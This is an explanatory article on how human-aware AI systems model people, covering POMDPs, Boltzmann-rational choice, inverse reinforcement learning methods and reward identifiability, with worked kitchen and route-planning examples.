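# Inverse Reinforcement Learning, POMDPs and Learned Human Models in Human-Aware AI

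## What does it mean for an AI system to model a person?

Human-aware AI is the branch of AI that deals with systems built to work alongside people. Such a system, called the assistant here, may be a household robot, a car that shares the road with pedestrians or a program that helps a doctor plan a treatment. It usually has a human model, which is any representation it uses to predict or interpret what a person does.

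*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) traces consistent use of the label "human-aware" to a 2005 paper on robot task planning. It counts a system as human-aware if its designers acknowledge that it will interact with people and let that fact shape the design. This definition is broad enough to include a system whose designer considered an explicit human model and decided against it. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gave the field much of its motivation. Kambhampati complained that AI's famous successes had taken place either far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in contests against them, as with chess and Go, while research on working with people got much less attention.

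### Two cupboards

A person walks across a kitchen towards one of two cupboards. Cupboard A holds the mugs and cupboard B holds the dinner plates. A robot could save the person a trip by fetching milk if they are making tea, or cutlery if they are laying the table. The person has not said which they are doing, so the robot can only infer it from how they move.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a helper that watches someone take plates in a simulated home, tracks the probabilities of several possible goals and fetches tableware that fits them. When the person picks up a second plate, one of the goals becomes more likely. The helper has to act early enough to be useful, but if it commits too early, it may have to undo its own work.

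Suppose the kitchen is a row of seven floor squares, numbered 0 to 6. Cupboard A is at square 0, cupboard B is at square 6, and the person starts on square 3. The person's problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical form for a problem in which each choice affects the next. An MDP has five parts.

- The state $s$ is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. Here it is the person's square.
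- The action $a$ is what the person can do: step left or step right.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On a dry floor a step left from square 3 leads to square 2 with probability 1. "Markov" means that the earlier route makes no difference.
- The reward function $R(s, a)$ scores actions in states and stands for what the person wants. For someone who wants a mug, the step that reaches A scores 1 and every other step scores 0.
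- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later.

Adding up the discounted rewards from time $t$ onwards gives the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ at 0.9, a mug reached on the third step is worth 0.9², or 0.81, at the outset. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

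$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the Q-values one step later:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

We can use the equation to calculate values backwards from the cupboard. For the person who wants a mug, stepping left is worth 1 from square 1, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 3. Stepping right from square 3 is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, because the person then has to turn back and reaches the cupboard in five steps in total.

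The discount factor γ affects whether the assistant can learn anything from a person's step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar row of squares. At γ = 0, only the step that reaches the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every step has the same value, because the walker can always get there eventually. In the kitchen, either extreme would make the first step from square 3 useless as evidence. The assistant can learn from that step only if the person cares about arriving sooner and can see more than one step ahead.

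The assistant has a harder problem than the person, because it does not know which cupboard the person is after. Its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden. What it can keep is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part given everything observed so far. If the hidden part is a fixed goal $g$, Bayes' rule updates the belief after each step:

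$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)\; b_t(g)$$

A goal becomes more probable when the observed step is one that a person with that goal would be likely to take. The hard part is specifying the term $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$, which requires the assistant to have some account of how people act on their goals.

### What the person wants, believes and plans

Suppose somebody moved the mugs from cupboard A to cupboard B last night. A person who does not know this wants a mug and walks to A. An assistant that knows the mugs were moved, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude that the person does not want a mug. To infer the goal correctly, the assistant must model separately what the person wants, what the person believes and how the person plans.

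Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a model built on this split in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In one animated scene, a student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck parked there, and turns back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model reached the same judgement by treating the student as someone solving a POMDP. A simpler version, in which the student always knows the true state of the world, could not jointly infer what he wanted and what he believed.

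The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The distribution $b^H$ over states of the world represents what the person believes, and it changes with each observation $o$ according to $P(b^H_t \mid o_t, b^H_{t-1})$. The rule $P(a_t \mid b^H_t, R)$ describes how the person plans, leading from beliefs and reward to an action. The assistant has a separate belief about the person, which may include guesses about what the person believes about the kitchen.

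A person's planner is the process that turns their reward function into a policy, including any mistakes they make. The assistant never observes the planner, so it has to assume how the person's policy depends on their reward function. This assumption is called the behavioural model.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The most common behavioural model is the Boltzmann-rational one. It assumes that a person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value:

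$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a')\right)}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. At moderate values, the person usually takes the better action and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. As β goes to infinity, the person always takes the best action.

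The kitchen example shows how much depends on this number. The table uses the Q-values above, with γ = 0.9, and the assistant starts with even odds between the cupboards.

| β | Chance that a person who wants A first steps left | Assistant's belief in A after two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| infinity | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the right item saves the person ten seconds and the wrong one wastes thirty. Ignoring the option of waiting for more evidence, fetching the milk saves time on average once the assistant's belief in A passes 75%. An assistant that assumes β = 10 sets off after the person's first step. One that assumes β = 1 is only 61% confident in A when the person arrives there, so it never sets off. If the assistant assumes β = ∞ and the person steps left and then right, neither goal is consistent with both steps, so every hypothesis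 gets probability zero and the update breaks down.

The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual form of the model sets β to 1, and estimating it for a particular person requires a known reward function. In the kitchen example, β = 1 describes someone who wanders almost at random, but with rewards ten times larger it would describe someone who walks fairly purposefully.

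*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews two justifications for this formula. The first is statistical. Among all the distributions that match certain facts about the observed behaviour, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which adds the least further assumption. The second comes from a theory of limited reasoning, in which a person must spend energy to find out which option is best. Neither justification shows that people choose this way, and the paper argues for richer models.

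*Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, distinguishes random errors from biases that push a person's choices in a consistent direction. The Boltzmann-rational model suits random errors. For any β of zero or more, it gives the better of two actions at least an even chance, so it can never predict that someone will choose the worse one more often than the better one. A person who turns left out of habit, long after the mugs have moved, keeps making the worse choice, and lowering β treats that habit as carelessness. A gap between the assumed behavioural model and the real person is called misspecification.

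### The person's picture of the assistant

The person in the kitchen also has some model of what the robot can do. Someone who thinks it cannot open the fridge will get the milk themselves, and may collide with the robot at the fridge door.

Kambhampati therefore says that an assistant should estimate both the person's goals and abilities, so that it can offer help or keep out of the way, and what the person believes about the assistant, so that it can behave as expected or explain itself when it cannot. His example is a search-and-rescue robot whose off-site human commander has a map of the area. The robot finds debris across the shortest route. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, which takes a lot of effort, or it can take another route and report that the first one is blocked. That report is the smallest correction to the commander's understanding that makes the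 detour reasonable. People also reason about what the assistant believes about them, and modeling these nested beliefs requires separate mathematics.

Which of the two models matters more depends on the person's role, and Tulli and colleagues name three. A supervisor guides or corrects the assistant, so the supervisor's model of the assistant matters most, because it is hard to correct an assistant without some idea of what it already knows. A teammate works with the assistant on a shared goal, such as laying the table, and both models matter equally. An end user only benefits from the help, so the assistant mainly needs a model of the user's goals and knowledge. One person can hold several of these roles within a short time.

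### What researchers have modelled

Tulli and colleagues also looked at which parts of a person researchers model. Their search of four AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI and ICAPS) found 312 papers from 2020 to 2023. They screened these down to 66, then kept the 46 that at least two reviewers found relevant.

An "overwhelming percentage" of the 46 papers modelled what people know, which the review takes to include their goals and preferences. Few modelled how people reason from that knowledge to a decision, and fewer still modelled the terms in which people think about a task. The reviewers suggest that good tools for modelling human reasoning are lacking. They describe the noisily rational model, whose standard version is the Boltzmann formula, as insufficient in many cases. Most papers treated the person as an end user. Only eight, by the review's citations, included user studies, although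 the reviewers regard such studies as the most reliable test of whether a human-aware system works.

The sample is small and loosely selected, and the papers in it are now three to six years old. The search required the word "plan", which let in papers on floor plans and urban planning, and it left out robotics conferences, where the reviewers would expect more papers that model people as supervisors and teammates. The shortage of work on human reasoning is still the most important finding here, because the assumption about reasoning in the kitchen example determined whether the milk arrived.

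### Four families of methods

Methods for modelling people differ mainly in what they take as given and what they leave the assistant to work out.

| Family | Takes as given | Infers |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Recorded behaviour, the workings of the task, a behavioural model | The person's reward function |
| Planning with hidden human states | The possible goals or states of mind, how each shows in behaviour, what counts as helping | A belief about which one holds now, and from it the assistant's next action |
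| Human models learned from data | Many examples of what people did in which situations | A policy that predicts the person's next action |
| Assistance games | A reward function that person and assistant share but only the person knows at the start, and an account of how the person acts on it | The reward function, while the two act together |

In IRL the recorded behaviour usually consists of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from a person doing the task. Several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations equally well, which is called partial identifiability. The simplest method in the third family is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the person's likely action from the situation. It needs no theory of why people act as they do, but the training examples must resemble the situations in which the assistant will use the predictions.

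The other three families all need such a theory, and the usual assumption is that people act nearly optimally for their goals. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case where this fails. A film service tries to infer a viewer's taste while the viewer is still sampling genres to find out what they like. The early choices are poor evidence of that taste, but a method that assumes a near-optimal viewer will treat them as reliable.

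## How can a machine infer what a person wants from what they do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) credits Rudolf Kálmán with posing a version of this problem in 1964 as "inverse optimal control". The methods that assistants use today mostly descend from machine learning work after 2000.

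### Constraints from optimal behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, and only the states that come next can make one action better than another. Write $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, $P_a$ for the table when the person always takes action $a$, and $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

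$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy. Each row of the inequality therefore takes one state and compares the average value of the next state after the demonstrator's action with the average after action $a$.

Suppose the person in the kitchen steps left from every square. The constraints then require each square's left neighbour to be worth at least as much as its right neighbour. A reward of 1 at cupboard A satisfies them, as does a reward of 100 there or one that rises gradually towards A. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because then no action is better than any other.

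To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell favour those under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. They also penalise large rewards, which tends to leave most states with zero reward. Martin's lecture slides list two more problems with the basic method. It needs the demonstrator's whole policy, when we usually see only a few recorded runs, and it assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. Ng and Russell also gave a version for recorded runs, but the assumption of optimality is harder to remove. Suppose the policy goes left from every square except square 2, where it mistakenly goes right. Someone following it from square 3 would move back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever. The constraints then allow only rewards that make this at least as good as walking on to the mugs.

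### Matching the demonstrator's results

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem of choosing among rewards by looking for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, even if that function remains unknown.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

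$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If the assistant's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the values of their policies also differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so this guarantee doesn't require knowing the true weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin falls below ε. The number of demonstrations needed for the algorithm's guarantee grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states.

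In tests on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that repeated the demonstrator's action in squares it had seen and moved at random elsewhere. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the learned policies reproduced all five. When the style was to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%, and the learned reward gave collisions a positive weight.

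Another style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars, which meant running into them. Here too the weight on collisions was slightly positive, although the demonstrator was supposed to be indifferent to them. The guarantee still holds because it covers only performance, but the mismatch in the weights matters for an assistant meant to infer what someone wants.

Matching features also does not determine a single policy, since many policies can produce the same feature totals. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the algorithm may have to mix several policies, picking one at random at the start of each run, and many different mixtures can match the demonstrator's totals.

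### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single answer. Their method starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it with every observed action, using the Boltzmann-rational model as the likelihood:

$$P(R \mid D) \ \propto\ P(R) \prod_{i} \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s_i, a'; R)\right)}$$

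Here $D$ is the set of observed state–action pairs, and $Q^*(\cdot\,; R)$ is the Q-value of acting optimally under the candidate reward $R$. A mistaken step now makes a reward function less probable without ruling it out, so the demonstrator can make mistakes. The assistant also does not need to see the whole policy. Ng and Russell's method is a special case that returns the most probable reward function when the policy is known and optimal and the prior favours rewards near zero.

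The two cupboards make a small example with only two candidate rewards. Drop the discounting and let each step cost the person 0.5 until they reach the cupboard they want. A step the wrong way adds two steps to the trip, so the Q-values of the two directions differ by 1 at every square between the cupboards. With β = 1, someone who wants A steps left with probability

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.731$$

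and someone who wants B steps left with probability 0.269. From an even prior, one step left gives

$$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.731 \times 0.5}{0.731 \times 0.5 + 0.269 \times 0.5} = 0.731$$

Each further step left multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.72. Three steps left give odds of $e^3$, about 20 to 1, and a belief in A of 0.953. A step to the right cancels a step to the left, so moving left, left, right brings the belief back to 0.731.

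The multiplication assumes, as Ramachandran and Amir state, that the person follows one fixed policy, so each action counts as separate evidence given the reward. If the person wants a plate but has misremembered where the plates are, one error causes all three steps. The formula treats them as three independent slips, which would be very unlikely, so 0.953 is too high.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each candidate reward requires solving the MDP for it, and there may be a great many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir wrote a sampler that moves between neighbouring reward functions and reuses most of the previous solution. In tests on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated demonstrators that were slightly suboptimal, it recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

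### Maximum entropy over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the Boltzmann likelihood can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good roads lead from home to work, and two of them share their first turn. The formula compares actions one junction at a time, so each of the two first turns gets 50%. The shared turn's 50% is then split between its two roads, so the three roads get 50%, 25% and 25%. On the way back the junctions come in a different order and the percentages change, although the person's preferences are the same.

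Their remedy assigns probabilities to whole routes. It uses the maximum-entropy distribution over routes that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where ζ is a route, $f_\zeta$ its total feature counts, θ the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ the sum of the numerator over all possible routes. Equally rewarding routes get equal probability, so each of the three roads gets a third. This also settles which of Abbeel and Ng's many matching policies to use.

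Fitting θ means maximising the probability of the observed routes. The logarithm of the formula is $\theta \cdot f_\zeta - \log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average feature count that the model predicts. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

which is the observed feature counts, $\tilde f$, minus the expected ones. If people take fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. With certain outcomes there are no false peaks, so the climb ends at the best weights.

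The difficulty is the sum over routes, whose number explodes with length. Soft value iteration avoids listing them. It works like the Bellman equation from the first section, but replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version that gives every action some credit:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

In the kitchen example, the assistant is now given that people starting from square 3 want a mug from A, and it has to estimate how much they dislike walking. The only feature is the number of steps, and the first guess for its weight is θ = −1. From square 6, people can only move left.

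The backward pass sets the value of A to 0 and of every other square to minus infinity, then applies the two equations repeatedly. After three sweeps, square 3 has a value of −3, the reward of the direct route. After five sweeps, its value is −2.66, because three routes with one detour now also count. The values settle at −1.65 for square 2, −2.47 for square 3 and −3.30 for square 4.

These values give the policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. From square 3 the person steps left with probability $\exp(-1 - 1.65 + 2.47)$, or about 84%.

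The forward pass starts the person at square 3, uses this policy to compute the probability of being on each square at each step, and adds up these probabilities to get the expected visits to each square. With θ = −1, the expected trip length is 4.4 steps.

Now suppose people take three steps on four trips out of five and five steps on the other, an average of 3.4. The gradient is 3.4 − 4.4 = −1.0, so the penalty per step must be larger than first guessed. Moving θ to −1.5 reduces the expected trip to 3.35 steps, slightly below the observed average, so the next gradient is positive. The process settles near θ = −1.45, where the expected and observed step counts agree.

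Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum over routes can also be infinite, even when every step carries a penalty. In this kitchen, the number of possible routes grows about 1.8-fold with each extra step, so if the penalty per step is less than about 0.59, the long routes outweigh the short ones and the values never converge. Barnes and colleagues had the same problem in Google's road network when rewards came close to zero.

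Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained each model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the remaining 7,403.

| Model | Distance matching the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matching |
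|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning is an earlier method for finding a reward under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than every alternative. Treating whole routes together gives a statistically significant but modest gain of about 2.6 percentage points on the stricter measure.

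The same method can guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. As in the cupboard problem, it compares how promising each destination looks from the driver's current position with how promising it looked at the start.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The 2008 method handles chance only approximately, because Ziebart and colleagues assumed that random outcomes have little effect on behaviour. In 2010, Ziebart replaced this treatment with one based on causal entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why. The entropy of a whole trajectory comes partly from the person's choices and partly from the world's randomness. Maximising the total makes the model favour actions with uncertain outcomes, as if people liked risk for its own sake. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each choice, given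 what the person knows when making it.

Suppose a person must choose between a dry path worth −2 and a wet path that is equally likely to be worth 0 or −4, so both are worth −2 on average. The 2008 equations average the exponentials of the values, which gives the wet path a value of −0.67 and predicts that the person takes the wet path 79% of the time. The causal version averages the values themselves and predicts 50%. The two versions agree when outcomes are certain, as on a road map.

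Economists had already developed the same model from different assumptions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that causal maximum entropy IRL and the economists' "dynamic discrete choice" models predict identical behaviour under standard settings. The economists assume that people always choose the best option, but that each option has a momentary benefit or drawback that only the person choosing can see. In the IRL reading, people gain something from varying their choices. An observer cannot distinguish these explanations using only states and actions, so a good fit is not evidence that the person's choices are errors.

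### Learning without a map

All these methods need hand-chosen features, and nearly all must solve the task again for each new guess at the reward. Re-solving the task is feasible for a kitchen or a road map, but not for a robot arm with unknown physics. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) replaced the exact solution with two models trained against each other.

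One part is a policy that acts in the environment. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a given step came from the demonstrator or from the policy:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-f(s,a,s')}}$$

The policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $f - \log \pi$. It improves by taking steps that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, while the discriminator keeps adjusting $f$ to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. Neither needs a model of the environment, and $f$ can be a neural network.

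In this form, $f$ ends up scoring how good each action is in the training environment. In the kitchen it would give points for stepping left. If somebody then puts a table in the way, so that the route to A first goes right, that reward drives the assistant into the table. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The part $g$ depends only on the state and serves as the reward, while $h$ accounts for the credit for getting closer to the goal. $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state and the outcome of each action is certain. A reward for being at A still works after the table has moved.

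The main comparison was with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a similar contest but keeps only the policy. The two did about equally well when the test environment matched the one in the demonstrations, but adversarial IRL did far better when the environment changed. The demonstrators were trained programs maximising a known reward, so the results show that the method can separate goals from surroundings, but not how well it works with people.

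### Why not just copy?

A program can often reproduce behaviour without inferring any reward, using GAIL or the simpler method of behaviour cloning. GAIL's results suggest that this is enough when the assistant will face the same situations as the demonstrator and only has to imitate or predict the demonstrator's behaviour.

A reward becomes useful when the situation changes, as with the table. It can also let the assistant do better than the person. The people in the kitchen averaged 3.4 steps to reach A, while an assistant that adopts their reward of −1.45 per step and plans without error takes three. This is an improvement only if the extra steps were mistakes. If people detour to avoid a wet patch that the features leave out, the assistant will walk through it.

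The same choice arises with language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. Training a model to predict the next token of answers that people wrote is behaviour cloning. IRL would instead look for a reward that scores those answers higher than the model's own, and could then use it to judge answers to questions that have no demonstrated answer. Because the outcome of adding a token is certain, the ordinary and causal versions of maximum entropy coincide. There are too many possible texts for a backward pass over all of them, so a practical method has to learn from samples, as adversarial IRL does.

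### Two hundred million road segments

Route planning gives a more practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A driving policy must specify an action at every junction for every possible destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of road segments. A reward needs only one number per turn, whatever the destination. Barnes and colleagues could compute and store these numbers in advance, then use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

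Their MDP for Google Maps had about 200 million states, each a road segment. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million, all from a two-week period. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every edge in the road network, and the final training run took 1.4 GPU-years.

Soft value iteration was the obstacle because it has to spread values from each destination across the map. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, merged road segments where there is no choice of route, and set the initial values using the best route to the destination instead of minus infinity. In the kitchen example, this initialization would give square 3 its value of −3 immediately and leave only the detours to add.

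They also developed Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which assumes that for the first $H$ steps the driver chooses noisily among all possible routes, as in maximum entropy IRL. After that, it assumes the driver takes the single best route, which an ordinary shortest-path search can find with little computation. Setting $H$ to infinity gives maximum entropy IRL, $H = 1$ gives the Bayesian model's junction-by-junction choice, and $H = 0$ gives maximum margin planning.

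A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24.1% in nine test cities.

Most of that gain came from richer reward models. In the test cities, RHIP matched 45.5% of car trips with a simple linear reward model and 50.3% with the largest one. With the same large model, the Bayesian and maximum entropy methods matched 49.9% and 50.1%. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's small lead statistically significant, but their threshold was a p-value of 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05.

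Some of the rewards the large model learned correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a higher reward for that segment, which cancelled the error and improved the routes. The data may also partly reflect Google's earlier choices of route, since the trips came from people using the app's navigation, and many were presumably following its suggestions.

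A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people weigh many options nearby and approximate the rest.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in two simulated tasks with human players. Its version of adversarial IRL learns one reward but several policies, each looking a different number of steps ahead, and chooses a blend for each situation. In new episodes, it correctly predicted the next action of 52 people crossing a road 64.7% of the time, against 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL. For 47 people driving on a highway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. A blend of several policies is more flexible than a single one, so better prediction alone does not prove that people plan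 this way. However, two measures derived from the inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported traits, one with anxiety and the other with motor impulsivity (a tendency to act without thinking).

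## Can behaviour reveal a goal completely when the person acts rationally?

No. Suppose an assistant has watched someone for so long that it knows exactly how often they take each action in each state, and suppose its behavioural model is correct. Many reward functions will still fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for people who follow the maximum causal entropy model. Pick any number $v(s)$ for each state. The reward

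$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

then produces exactly the observed policy π, and $v(s)$ turns out to be the value of each state.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With seven states and two actions in each, the reward consists of 14 numbers. The policy provides only seven independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves seven degrees of freedom in the reward, however long the assistant watches.

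### Potential shaping

Let the reward for a step depend on the next state $s'$ as well, and let the potential Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Entering a state with a positive potential earns a bonus, and leaving it incurs a slightly larger charge. Once discounted, the charge exactly cancels the bonus, so along any route only one term survives:

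$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

This term depends only on where the person starts, so it is the same for every route from there. Every Q-value in a state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, and the best action stays the best. The Boltzmann-rational model also predicts the same behaviour, because every exponential in its formula is multiplied by $\exp(-\beta\,\Phi(s))$, which cancels. Kang proves the same for the maximum causal entropy model.

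Suppose a person can walk straight home or go by way of a shop, where they need nothing. Each leg of the walk has a reward of −1, and once home they stay there and receive no further reward. If Φ(shop) = 10, Φ = 0 everywhere else and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 9 to the reward for entering the shop and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is 9 and the two changes cancel. The shaped rewards for the two legs of the detour are −1 + 9 = 8 and −1 − 10 = −11.

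| Reward used | γ | Straight home | Via the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Shaped | 0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| True | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Shaped | 0.5 | −1 | +2.5 |

At γ = 0.9, no observation of this person can distinguish the two rewards. But an assistant might infer the shaped reward and then plan with γ = 0.5, perhaps because its designers gave it a shorter horizon than the person has. The penalty for leaving the shop is then discounted to 5, while the bonus is 9, so the assistant overvalues the detour by 4 and heads for the shop.

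A smaller mismatch can have the same effect. If Φ(shop) is 100, planning with γ = 0.89 adds 1 to the detour's value, which is enough to make it look better than going straight home.

### Moving reward between outcomes

Potential shaping causes no problems when only the transitions change, provided that the reward for each step depends on where the step leads, because the bonuses and penalties then cancel along any route. A different ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call S'-redistribution (redistribution across successor states), does cause problems when the transitions change. When an action has several possible outcomes, behaviour depends only on the average reward over them, so moving reward from one outcome to another changes no choice as long as the average stays the same.

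Their example is a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for either diagonal, while another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal. A step to the right averages 1 under both. If the rewards for landing on the left are the same with the signs reversed, a step to the left averages −1 under both, and a step up or down averages 0.

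The two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor every step lands straight ahead, so the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. Redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that never happen in the observed environment.

Many methods store one reward for each state and action, regardless of the next state. Potential shaping then becomes harmful under new transitions as well, because the bonus for an action is an average over the states it used to lead to. The reward for stepping left that drove an assistant into a table in the previous section had this defect.

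### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the three standard behavioural models. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by potential shaping and redistribution. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies in the observed environment. If the assistant will act in that same environment, with the same discount factor, it can use any reward that fits the behaviour.

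More ambiguity remains if the person always acts optimally. Their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. In the kitchen, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 who wants a mug steps left from square 3 82% of the time. Dividing the log-odds of that step by 10 gives the gap between the two Q-values, 0.15. An optimal person steps left every time, whether the gap is 0.15 or 15.

All the rewards that fit an optimal person's behaviour share the same best policies, as long as the person sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. But these rewards can rank all the other policies differently, which matters when an assistant cannot carry out a best policy and must choose among the rest. People who make occasional mistakes of a known kind are therefore more informative than people who make none.

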